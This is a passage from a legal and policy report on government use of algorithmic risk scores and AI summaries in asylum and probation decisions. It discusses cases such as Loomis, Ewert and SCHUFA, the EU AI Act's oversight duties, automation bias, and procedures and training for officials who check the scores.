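The Home Office concluded that the tools had not affected the quality of decisions, apparently because caseworkers reached similar proportions of each outcome with and without them. This is a weak test, because wrong refusals and wrong grants can cancel out in the totals. Suppose caseworkers grant asylum in 60 of 100 cases without the tools and in 60 of 100 similar cases with them. In the second group, they might have wrongly refused five people because a summary left something out and wrongly granted asylum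 to five others.

In March 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They argue that a caseworker who relies on an AI summary may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, or base a refusal on a factual mistake. They also think asylum seekers have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and to see the summary. The department apparently doesn't tell them or show them the summary, and the barristers think this is probably unlawful.

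The Home Office says that the tools only assist caseworkers, who cannot use them alone to make a decision and still have to open the full documents. The barristers reply that a caseworker can open a document without reading it, and that one who checked everything in full would save hardly any time. This slightly overstates the problem, because a good summary can help someone find their way through a long transcript that they then read. But a caseworker with a backlog will be tempted to skip the transcript, and the barristers found no clear instruction to read all of it.

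The barristers wrote their opinion for a campaign group, using only public information about the pilot, and it doesn't have the force of a court ruling. Their argument for disclosure is still persuasive, at least for the interview summaries. Asylum seekers know what they said, so they are well placed to spot mistakes. They can already use the transcript and recording to correct a false statement in a refusal letter, but without the summary they can't tell whether the caseworker ignored an important answer or never saw it.

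A wrong summary can also mislead the presenting officer. Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police held her for two weeks, but the summary gives two days. The caseworker refuses her claim, partly because her later witness statement mentions two weeks and so seems to contradict the interview. The presenting officer prepares to cross-examine her about the apparent change in her story. If he reads the transcript first, he will see that her story never changed. He should then drop the point and tell the judge that the refusal letter is wrong.

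Other tools produce results that would be harder to answer in cross-examination. The Netherlands uses Casematcher to find similar asylum claims. In a 2024 editorial described by EIN, researchers and the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for survivors of torture and trafficking, warned that officials might count a familiar story against a claimant as copied and an unusual one as unlikely. How closely a claim resembles others is not enough to show whether it is true. People who flee the same militia, for example, often have similar experiences.

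### Loomis and the written warnings

Courts outside Britain have considered more directly how a person can contest a score. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. His pre-sentence report rated him high-risk on COMPAS, the commercial tool whose formula is secret, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to prison.

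Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it. He also objected that the score relied on data about groups and took account of his sex. The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers in the assessment because they came from public records and from what he had said.

Checking the answers used to calculate a person's risk score would reveal if someone else's conviction had been included, but not a fault in the formula like the one in the Dutch OxRec software.

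The Wisconsin court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They can't use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. A pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
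- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular retesting as populations change
- the makers developed it to help corrections departments with decisions such as treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

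A commentary in the *Harvard Law Review* argued in 2017 that these warnings would do little to make judges more sceptical. Judges can't learn from the warnings how serious each problem is, and most have no other way to find out. A judge who reads that a score of 8 out of 10 may be too high for a Black defendant still doesn't know whether 7 or 4 would be more accurate. The warnings are also easy to skip because the same text appears in every report.

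Nobody in the case tested the warnings on judges, so this criticism is a prediction. More specific information may work better, and a presenting officer could give figures such as how many people with the same score were reconvicted.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *Loomis* but wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked, and got few answers. Officials who rely on a score in a hearing should at least be able to explain it better than those lawyers could.

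### Ewert and tools that nobody has tested on a group

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put more responsibility on the agency. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal custody, challenged five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. They included the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and Static-99, an earlier version of STATIC-99R. Researchers had developed and tested the five tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that the service had not shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

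Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to make sure the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that this duty covers the results of risk tools. They ruled that the service had broken the law because it had known of concerns about cultural bias since 2000 but had not done the research to find out whether they were justified. Two judges disagreed because they thought the duty covered the accuracy of records, such as criminal history, but not the validity of tests.

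The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, partly because he had not proved that the tools gave false results for Indigenous prisoners, and it didn't order the service to stop using the tools. But he won the main point without having to show how wrong his own scores were, which he could hardly have done without data on many other prisoners.

*Loomis* allowed courts to keep using a tool that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, as long as the report warned them. *Ewert* required the prison service itself to investigate the problem, so a warning would not have been enough. The Canadian approach is more useful to the person being scored, who seldom has the money or data for a validation study. Neither judgment binds a British tribunal, and *Ewert* depended on the wording of a Canadian statute. Even so, if nobody has tested a tool on people from the appellant's background, a presenting officer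 should tell the judge, and should not claim to know whether the score is too high or too low.

### A fair and an unfair account of the same score

The presenting officer in the deportation appeal at the start of this section could have described the man's score in this way:

> "The Probation Service has found that the appellant is a risk to the public. He is likely to reoffend, and nothing he has told the tribunal today changes that expert assessment."

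This turns a 34% chance into a likelihood and a formula's result into an expert's finding. It also tells the judge to disregard anything that has happened since. A fair account would be longer:

> "Fourteen months ago, a probation formula put the appellant's chance of reconviction within two years at 34%. That means about a third of past offenders with similar answers were reconvicted, and about two-thirds were not. The formula does not count the alcohol treatment he has since completed, which may have lowered his risk. The Home Secretary still relies on the seriousness of the robbery and on the two appointments he missed after his release. The full assessment is in the bundle."

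The officer is still arguing for deportation, but the man's lawyer can now check the answers in the assessment, call evidence about the treatment, and explain that the man missed one of the appointments because he was in hospital.

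## Legal rules that keep the decision with a person

A fair account of a score helps the person being assessed only if the decision-maker is free to reject the score. Several European rules are meant to guarantee that freedom, by restricting decisions that software makes alone or by requiring an official who can understand and overrule the software. American rules tend to focus more on testing the tool and disclosing how it works.

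### The Council of Europe's rules for probation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) contains 30 rules written specifically for prison and probation services. They are not binding. The Council asks the governments of its 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, to "be guided" by them, so a person on probation could not win a case by citing them alone. At a webinar summarised in EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* (2025), panellists advised each service to start by writing its own AI policy in line with the rules. Staff would then have to follow the rules as part of their employer's policy.

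Rule 6 provides for human review and an effective complaints procedure when a decision based on AI affects someone's rights. A draft of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024) applies this both to decisions that AI makes and to those it only assists. Suppose an officer puts a man on weekly reporting mainly because of his high score, and he objects. The officer should tell him what part the score played, and someone should look at his case again. Rerunning the formula would not be a review, because the same answers would produce the same score.

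Rule 18 covers case files and automatic alerts about non-compliance, and it leaves "final responsibility" with professionals. It isn't the rule on risk scores, though it could easily be mistaken for it. If a man's tag triggers an alert because he came home 20 minutes after his curfew, his officer has to find out whether his train was late before she decides what to do. The software can't decide that he should go back to court.

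Under rule 20, services should use the results of a risk assessment only for risk management, and appropriately designated professionals should take the decisions that follow from it. An officer can therefore use a high score to propose drug treatment or closer supervision, but not to argue that someone deserves a harsher punishment for a past offence. However, the recommendation doesn't define "risk management", so a prosecutor could argue that a longer prison sentence manages risk too.

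In the draft explanatory report, the Council of Europe also says that staff should revise a risk assessment as the person's life changes, and that the assessment should help to identify ways of reducing the risk as well as justify restrictions. If a man finishes a treatment programme in March, his officer shouldn't wait for next January's review to reconsider his risk level.

Rule 28 calls for independent, competent evaluators to check the technology regularly, and for the initial budget to include the cost. An officer can't do this herself, but she can record her answers accurately and report results that look wrong. Regular checks might have caught the faults in OxRec much sooner.

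### The AI Act's ban and its high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds the 27 member states but not the United Kingdom. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits to predict whether a person will commit an offence. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

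The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that OxRec looked at first like a banned system, since it predicts offending from a profile. It decided that the ban did not apply because officers do not base their final assessment solely on profiling. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that the practice would be illegal without human involvement. The officer's own assessment therefore carries considerable legal weight, and if she copies the risk band into her report without considering the interview, she undermines the reason for allowing the tool.

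The Act lists reoffending tools that the ban doesn't cover as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. This includes probation work, because the Act counts the execution of criminal penalties as law enforcement. An agency can't avoid the high-risk rules by saying its tool only does preparatory work, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

### What human oversight means under the Act

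Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
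- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or override its output
- interrupt it safely.

To interpret an OxRec result of 49%, one point below the high band, a Dutch officer needs to know that the formula was developed using data on Swedish prisoners and which of her answers raised the score. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that training did not explain the tool well enough for officers to recognise when it was less reliable. Officers also had to complete OxRec for every suspect or offender, so an officer could disagree with the result but still had to include it in her report.

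The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias is weak because an agency could show every officer a warning about over-reliance and claim that they are now aware of it, even if they go on copying scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, the developer of a risk tool has no control over how many reports an officer must finish in a week.

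With some exceptions, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for reoffending scores. The Dutch service's use of a second officer or a colleague's review during the OxRec pause therefore goes further than Article 14 would require for OxRec itself.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. A probation service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. To the extent that the service controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

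The requirement for authority could matter a great deal in a busy office. If an officer needs her manager's approval to depart from a risk band, and he nearly always refuses, she doesn't have the authority to oversee the tool. The agency could assign oversight to the manager instead, but he would need the time and evidence to examine her cases properly.

Deployers must also, without undue delay, stop using a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk to people's rights. The Dutch organisations' seven-month delay in pausing OxRec would be hard to defend under Article 26.

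None of these high-risk duties applied at the time, and they still don't. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. The ban in Article 5 remains in force. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, writing before the postponement, gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for most of the duties covering OxRec, because the Act allows public bodies more time for systems they already use. A significant change to a system's design can end that extra time, so an agency that retrains an old formula might have to comply earlier than one that leaves it alone. This could discourage agencies from fixing a faulty formula.

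### Whether OxRec is AI at all

The Dutch probation organisations told the inspectors that the AI Act did not apply to OxRec because the tool does not keep learning. But the Act says an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a tool can meet the definition without adapting. Most machine-learning systems don't keep learning either, because their developers train them on past cases and then leave them unchanged.

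It is harder to decide whether OxRec can "infer" how to produce an output from its input, as the Act's definition requires. Inferring must mean more than basic data processing, or a pocket calculator would qualify. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid argued that OxRec qualifies because its weights came from records that labelled whether and when each Swedish prisoner reoffended. Computer scientists call learning from labelled examples "supervised machine learning".

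OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. The researcher decides in advance which factors to include and how they combine, and the calculation only finds the weights. A neural network might identify young men with many convictions as a separate risk group without a researcher specifying that combination. On a narrow reading of "infer", only the neural network would count as inferring.

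Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this difference can settle the matter. Many spam filters use naive Bayes, a method that also only finds weights within a fixed structure, but computer scientists call it machine learning. The label seems to depend partly on the user's profession. Purpose may be a better way to distinguish the two, since classical statistics is mostly used to test explanations and machine learning to predict new cases. OxRec is meant to predict, which favours the inspectors' view.

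The European Commission's guidelines exclude some very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines thirteen factors, so a rule that simple could not replace it. The guidelines' interpretation of the definition otherwise seems broad, but it doesn't bind the courts.

The inspectors' reasoning about the tools for sexual offences is less convincing. They decided that STATIC-99R and two related tools are not AI because people devised the scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that the exception for human-made rules seems meant for simple software that carries out instructions, such as a database search for last month's customers. STATIC-99R also rests on statistical research into who reoffends. Its developers turned the results into whole points, which makes the tool easier to use but hardly changes its effect on the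 man it scores.

If every formula with weights drawn from data counts as AI, the Act will cover many ordinary statistical formulas in medicine, education and lending, although not all of them would be high-risk. If such formulas are not AI, the Act will not cover a tool that can affect someone's liberty, even though it classifies the tool's field as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not settle the question and expect the EU's Court of Justice to decide it.

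For someone facing a criminal court, the broad reading makes more sense, because a wrong score does the same damage whatever method produced it. Staff may also rely on the simpler tools at least as much as on OxRec. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that officers' final judgements matched the sexual-offence tools in 82.1% of cases, compared with 78% for OxRec.

The Council of Europe's recommendation largely avoids the problem because it covers "related digital technologies" as well as AI, and the draft explanatory report gives algorithmic risk assessment tools as an example. An officer who follows the recommendation therefore doesn't need to know whether her tool is AI.

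### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Data protection law also applies to automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Until 2023, an organisation that only supplied scores could argue that it made no decisions.

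A lender refused a woman a loan because of her poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from either side, because SCHUFA would say that it had made no decision, and the lender would say that its decision was not automated and that it didn't know the formula.

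A similar gap can arise in probation. Suppose a man's score puts him in the high band, his officer adopts that band, and he has to report every week. The officer says she made the decision, while the developer says it only supplied a formula. If she adopts the band in nearly every case, then under the *SCHUFA* reasoning the calculation would count as the decision, even though she signed the form.

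The judgment doesn't apply directly to most criminal justice work, because the GDPR excludes authorities that process data to investigate crime or carry out sentences. A separate EU directive covers them. Article 11 of that directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. A court could well apply *SCHUFA* to Article 11, because its wording is close to the GDPR's. The Dutch inspectors applied the GDPR itself to the probation organisations' tools when they found that the required privacy assessments were missing. If the GDPR does cover those tools, the judgment could apply to OxRec more directly.

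Even so, OxRec would probably not meet the test in most cases. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid describes research at VU Amsterdam in which the OxRec score and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgement. For violent reoffending, OxRec was the strongest factor. But the researchers did not think it decisive, and a judge then forms her own view of the officer's advice. The decision therefore relies less on the score than that of a lender that refuses almost everyone with a poor score, although the Court did not say how much reliance is too much.

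An office that sets reporting schedules directly from risk bands is more exposed to legal challenge, especially if its officers rarely change the result. An officer should record which facts about the person she considered and why they support her decision, because a note such as "High risk, weekly reporting" only repeats the score and doesn't show that the decision was her own.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

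UK courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, and Parliament has since rewritten the British rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

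The Act has one set of these rules for general use, which covers most immigration decisions, and another for law enforcement, which includes carrying out sentences. Under the previous law, an authority could take a significant decision solely by automated means only if legislation required or authorised it. The Act keeps a strict limit on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It allows other solely automated decisions, but the person must be told about the decision and be able to make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards have exceptions, for example where applying them would prejudice the prevention of crime.

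A probation service could therefore, in principle, let software set reporting levels from age and criminal record alone. The stricter rule would apply if the software also used information about someone's mental health.

Suppose an officer in Leeds is reviewing how often 30 people must report, and the software has already filled in a frequency for each. She is meaningfully involved if she opens the files, checks what has changed and is free to enter a different frequency, but almost certainly not if she approves all 30 in ten minutes. The Dutch data protection authority, in advice quoted by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, adds that the person who intervenes must know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision.

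The British safeguards have an obvious weakness, because the agency itself first judges whether its officer was meaningfully involved in the decision. If it judges that the officer was, it need not offer the safeguards. A person whose file nobody read would have to suspect this before he could complain that the agency hadn't told him the decision was automated.

### Where American rules differ

No general federal law in the United States gives people a right to a human decision about their supervision or release. Defendants mostly rely on the constitutional right to due process, which did not help Eric Loomis much. Some American statutes attach legal consequences directly to the risk score. For example, under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners can earn time credits towards early transfer out of prison, but those rated above low risk generally can't use them unless a warden approves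 an individual petition.

This reverses the usual order of human review. Under the statute, a low score is enough to meet the risk condition. A prisoner with a medium score has to convince a warden that he would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk and is unlikely to reoffend. The warden can correct a score that is too high, but nothing in this step prompts anyone to question one that is too low.

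However, the First Step Act is stricter about testing than many European rules are. The Department of Justice must review and validate the federal tool every year and publish the results, so a fault like OxRec's could have lasted seven years only if reviewers had missed it several times.

Idaho's law on pretrial tools gives defendants access to information that Loomis lacked. Since 2019 it has required tool builders to open the data and records behind a tool to public inspection, and has barred them from claiming trade secrecy to avoid this. A defendant can also review the calculations behind his own score, so an Idaho officer who relies on a score should expect the defence to check those calculations. But the right to inspect them is of little use to a defendant whose lawyer has no time to do it.

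### Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that officials can supervise a risk score if they have the power and the information. Ben Green, who worked on the risk-score experiments with Chen described earlier, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials have discretion, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

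Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect. They judge a tool's accuracy poorly, often override it when it is right, and can add their own bias when they correct it. Calling their involvement "meaningful" states an aim but doesn't show that people can achieve it.

He then argues that oversight rules do harm by making bad tools look acceptable. An agency that faces complaints about a formula can reply that an officer always has the final say. The tool stays in use, and if something goes wrong, the officer who trusted it is blamed instead of the people who bought it. The Dutch Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid partly took this line in its response to the OxRec faults, calling the tool a "mirror" for professional judgement. The officer's part in the advice is a reason to doubt that a wrong score decided a case, but it does not excuse the formula's faults.

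Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms may be too strong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County still investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and a minority of bail judges made better predictions than the tool. Both groups had relevant information that the formula lacked or had lost. These examples support oversight by well-informed staff, but not by an officer who has only a score and a deadline.

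Another argument for these rules is that a human decision has value even when it is no more accurate than the risk score. An officer can listen to the person being assessed, explain the decision and show mercy for reasons unrelated to risk. Green's argument doesn't refute this. But an agency that keeps officers involved for these reasons shouldn't also present the officers as protection against a faulty formula.

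The AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone, because high-risk systems must also meet standards for accuracy, data quality and record-keeping. This is a good defence of Article 14, which adds oversight to other protections. It is less persuasive where a person's involvement removes a protection. OxRec avoids the ban in Article 5 because an officer makes the final assessment, and the British safeguards don't apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful. In both cases the agency benefits from having an officer in the process, whether or not the officer can spot a bad score.

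Green's proposal also has a drawback. Judges and officers would keep deciding without the tool while an agency gathered its evidence, and their unaided decisions can be erratic, as the Harris County bail study found. But the testing need not take years. Before the Dutch organisations bring OxRec back, they could give officers old cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the wrong scores the officers catch.

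## Training and working procedures for officials

A legal right to reject a risk score is of little use to an officer who saw the score before forming her own view, or who has no time to check it. Agencies can address these problems by changing the order of steps in an assessment, the forms officers complete and the training they receive. Researchers have tested the order of steps in experiments with simulated cases, but support for the other changes comes mostly from what has gone wrong without them.

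### Judging the case before seeing the score

Under this procedure, the officer estimates the risk before she sees the score, so that she can't anchor on it. She reads the papers, interviews the defendant and enters a provisional estimate with a line of reasons. The software saves her entry and displays the score, and she then enters her final judgement. Anyone who reads the file later can see how much she changed her estimate after seeing the score.

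*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read witness testimonies and judged a series of defendants. One group saw a supposed AI system's assessment before judging, and the other saw it afterwards. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly those who saw them before judging.

This supports delaying the score, but the task differed from predicting reoffending. In an example case from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, the participant read seven testimonies of the defendant's innocence. Someone with evidence that clear can tell that an assessment of guilt is wrong, but a probation officer can't know in advance who will reoffend.

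Delaying the score also has a drawback, because officers may then disregard a score that is right. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had already committed to a prediction rarely changed it, although the tool was more accurate. An agency with a well-tested tool therefore loses more by delaying the score than an agency with a doubtful one.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) proposes a more selective design, in which the person predicts first and the software shows the score only if a second formula indicates that it would improve the prediction. In the researchers' data, the risk tool was more accurate than the person in only 33.31% of predictions. But this design would suit courts badly, because a formula would determine which defendants' officers saw a score. Officers in England and Wales have to calculate the scores for court reports anyway,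 so their agency could delay a score but not withhold it.

The Dane County trial can't show when officers should see the score, because Imai and colleagues randomised only whether the commissioner saw it. Delaying the score would also help less when a supervising officer remembers last year's score than when an officer is writing a first report.

### Reasons for agreeing with the score

Many agencies ask for reasons only when an officer departs from the score, which makes agreement the quicker choice. Every officer could instead state on a form which fact about the person best supports her conclusion and which counts most against it. If she departs from the score, she should also state whether the formula already includes her reason.

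Having to account for decisions seems to reduce automation bias in other fields, but US federal probation officers had to justify professional overrides in writing and still mostly cited factors the tool had already measured. Giving officers a blank box for their reasons is therefore not enough.

Kemshall (2021), in *Bias and error in risk assessment and management*, a paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, offers better questions. She recommends that officers:

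- write down their first impression and the evidence for it
- check it against contrary views and evidence
- make a deliberate effort to find evidence for the opposite view
- ask whether new information contradicts what they already believe
- ask why that information makes them uncomfortable and why they want to discount it
- consider what other outcomes it points to
- work out how it should change the assessment and the plan for managing the risk.

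These checks target confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits an existing view. Kemshall bases them on research into how people misjudge risk but reports no trial of them. She also warns officers not to overlook information that is "dull, abstract, statistical and old". Most risk scores fit that description, so officers who follow her advice will sometimes trust a score more than they did at first.

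If an officer writes eight reports a week and takes four minutes on each note explaining why she agrees with the risk score, she will spend about half an hour a week on these notes. Stock phrases are a bigger problem than the time. If 40 of her 50 notes read "score consistent with interview", her manager can't tell from those 40 how she reached her conclusions.

### Showing the error range and the main items

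A bare score of 47.5% looks more exact than it is. As a rough guide, if p is the reconviction rate among n past offenders with the same answers, the 95% error range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 past offenders, the range is about 43 to 52%. With 5,000, it is about 46 to 49%. If the high band starts at 45%, only the larger sample's range falls entirely within it. Tools based on regression need a more complicated calculation, but the officer would read the result the same way.

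The range describes uncertainty about the group's reconviction rate. It does not justify an officer choosing 52% for a man she dislikes and 43% for a man she likes. It also does not account for changes in policing since the developers collected the data, and it would not have revealed the swapped formulas in OxRec.

The screen should also list the items that most raised or lowered the score. An officer who sees that previous convictions added 0.9 to the score is less likely to raise the risk again for the same convictions. She may also notice a conviction that belongs to someone else. However, the list could also lead officers to stop opening the original records, as De-Arteaga and colleagues feared for the Allegheny hotline workers.

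An agency that owns its formula can make these changes cheaply, but a company that rents out a commercial tool may treat the weights as a trade secret. In either case, the agency should test the new screen on its own officers. Green and Chen (2019) argue in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that researchers have to study how people and algorithms work together, as well as evaluate the model.

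### Second review

A second officer can catch a careless rating, a prejudice or a defensive decision that the first officer missed. Agencies can't review every case this way, so they should review all overrides and the cases where a small change would matter most, such as scores within three points of a band boundary. They should also review a random sample of cases in which the officer agreed with the score, because if agencies review only overrides, officers will learn that agreement avoids scrutiny.

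The reviewer should read the evidence and form a view before seeing the first officer's conclusion. Otherwise he may anchor on her judgement, just as she may have anchored on the score.

Experience with supervisors' approval is discouraging. Overrides in US federal probation needed a supervisor's approval, yet they mostly made predictions worse. In the US immigration agency, supervisors overruled officers who wanted to release people. A reviewer who fears the same bad publicity as the first officer will probably make the same mistake, so a colleague from another office may be a more useful reviewer than the officer's own manager.

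Suppose an office writes 200 reports a month and reviews the 30 with borderline scores, the 20 with overrides, and a sample of 10 others. At 20 minutes each, these 60 reviews take 20 hours a month, or about half a week of one officer's time. The service already has more work than its staff can do.

### Checking the answers with the person

Before the score appears, the officer should read the recorded answers back to the person being assessed and ask what is wrong or out of date. This can catch a conviction that belongs to somebody else, a job that ended last month or a misunderstanding in the interview. An officer who checks the answers after seeing the score may be tempted to change only those that would move the person into the risk band the officer expected.

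The Council of Europe's draft explanatory report asks services to tell people when and how AI assists decisions about them, and calls for inaccurate data to be corrected quickly. A person may lie about his work or drinking, so the officer should ask for payslips or call the treatment service when an answer matters. The person also can't tell the officer whether the formula gives his answers the right weight.

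Newer AI systems have made this check more important. Probation staff in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe, which records and summarises meetings. According to McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, it summarised over 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026 and reportedly halved the time staff spent on notes. If a man says he is "not working Mondays" and the summary reads "not working", the officer could enter the wrong answer into an otherwise sound statistical formula.

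McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also cite a recommendation that courts use AI translation, which could leave an officer without a human interpreter. Officers who depend on machine translation should ask defendants to repeat important answers in their own words. Defendants with cognitive impairments may need someone to help them do this.

It may take ten minutes, though time saved by the automated notes could offset some of that. But the time such tools are said to save can be lost to extra work for other staff. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire police used a language model to draft witness statements. The officers taking statements had less to do, but disclosure officers and prosecutors had more, because police had to disclose every version.

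### Reporting pressure or a suspect tool

An officer who suspects a faulty formula can rarely prove it from her own cases, so she needs somebody to send them to. If five officers in different towns each report a prisoner whose score seems oddly low, a central team can recalculate the five scores by hand and compare them with the software's. Such a check might have exposed the OxRec swap years earlier.

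The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces that their policies must include plans for system failures and ways for users of AI to raise concerns. A probation service could copy this fairly easily. The person who receives concerns should have the power to suspend the tool, and the officer who raised the concern should get a written answer.

Officers need a way to report pressure from a manager to someone outside their own line of management. The officer should record who asked for a change, what that person asked for and whether they offered any new fact about the person being assessed. Kemshall notes that a blame culture stops organisations from learning, so errors recur. The same seems likely here, since few officers will report a manager if they think it will end their chances of promotion.

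### Monitoring agreement and overrides

Once officers record a provisional estimate, an agency can measure how much the score influences them in real cases. It can use the calculation from Green and Chen's experiment, replacing the average estimate of people who hadn't seen the score with the officer's own first estimate.

The agency should do this separately for scores above and below the first estimate, and for different groups. If an office's estimates move 70% of the way towards higher scores for Black defendants and 40% for white defendants, somebody should read the files. Race shouldn't be the only comparison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment also predicted when Virginia's judges departed from the tool's recommendation. Some of these departures may be defensible, such as leniency towards young people.

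Small numbers make comparisons between individual officers unreliable. If officers override the score in 10 of 100 cases for one group and 5 of 100 for another, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 cases in each group, rates of 10% and 5% would be strong evidence of a real difference, though not of its cause. Most officers would need years to handle that many cases, so the agency should look for patterns across an office first.

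Managers should also compare the final decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Research on the faulty Allegheny scores, summarised by Talking Machines, found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than in the tool's results. An agency that had punished staff for overriding the tool could have increased the disparities.

The calculations take little work once the data exist. The main risk is that a manager turns the agreement rate into a target and officers then adjust their provisional estimates to meet it.

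### What training should cover

Officers first need to know what a score means. A good test is to ask them to explain a score of 47.5% to a defendant without using the word "risk". They should describe what past offenders with similar assessment answers did, rather than predict what the defendant will do.

Officers also need an up-to-date sheet on each tool's faults, which should list where and when researchers tested the tool, for which groups it works less well and which important facts it omits. Kemshall lists the features an acceptable tool must have, including validation on a relevant population and consistent results between assessors. Scotland's Risk Management Authority rates tools against such criteria in its published guide, RATED. An officer can't choose her agency's tool, but she can use these criteria to learn when to doubt it.

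To practise consistent rating, officers can score the same files separately and then compare answers. Simple agreement is a flattering measure because some answers match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two officers agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, so they achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance. The trainer can then find the items they disagreed on and write a rule for each, such as a minimum number of weekly hours that counts as employment.

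Some practice cases should have wrong scores. A few scores might be based on a factual error that the officer could find in the file, and others might be wrong because the formula leaves out an important fact. In at least one case, the formula itself should be faulty, so that officers learn they can't catch every error by reading carefully.

For bias training, Kemshall's list of common errors is more useful than a general appeal to be fair. The errors include overreacting to a vivid but improbable danger, giving small improvements too much weight, and doing assessments so routinely that officers miss warning signs. In one of her examples, a man offends after losing his job, and his officer concludes that he needs work. But he offends whenever he is under stress, and unemployment is only one source of it.

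Kemshall thinks that nobody can be free of bias but that officers can learn to recognise it. But learning about bias in general may not be enough, because forensic evaluators readily see it in colleagues and miss it in themselves. An officer is more likely to notice her own bias if the trainer gives her twenty of her old reports and asks her to compare the words she used for different groups.

### Whether training changes decisions

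An officer can leave a course convinced that she will question scores more carefully and then go on copying them. Agencies should therefore measure her decisions as well as her opinions. Suppose a trainer gives officers 40 old cases, 10 of which have deliberately wrong scores, before the course and a similar set afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores caught, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
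| Correct scores rejected, out of 30 | 3 | 12 |
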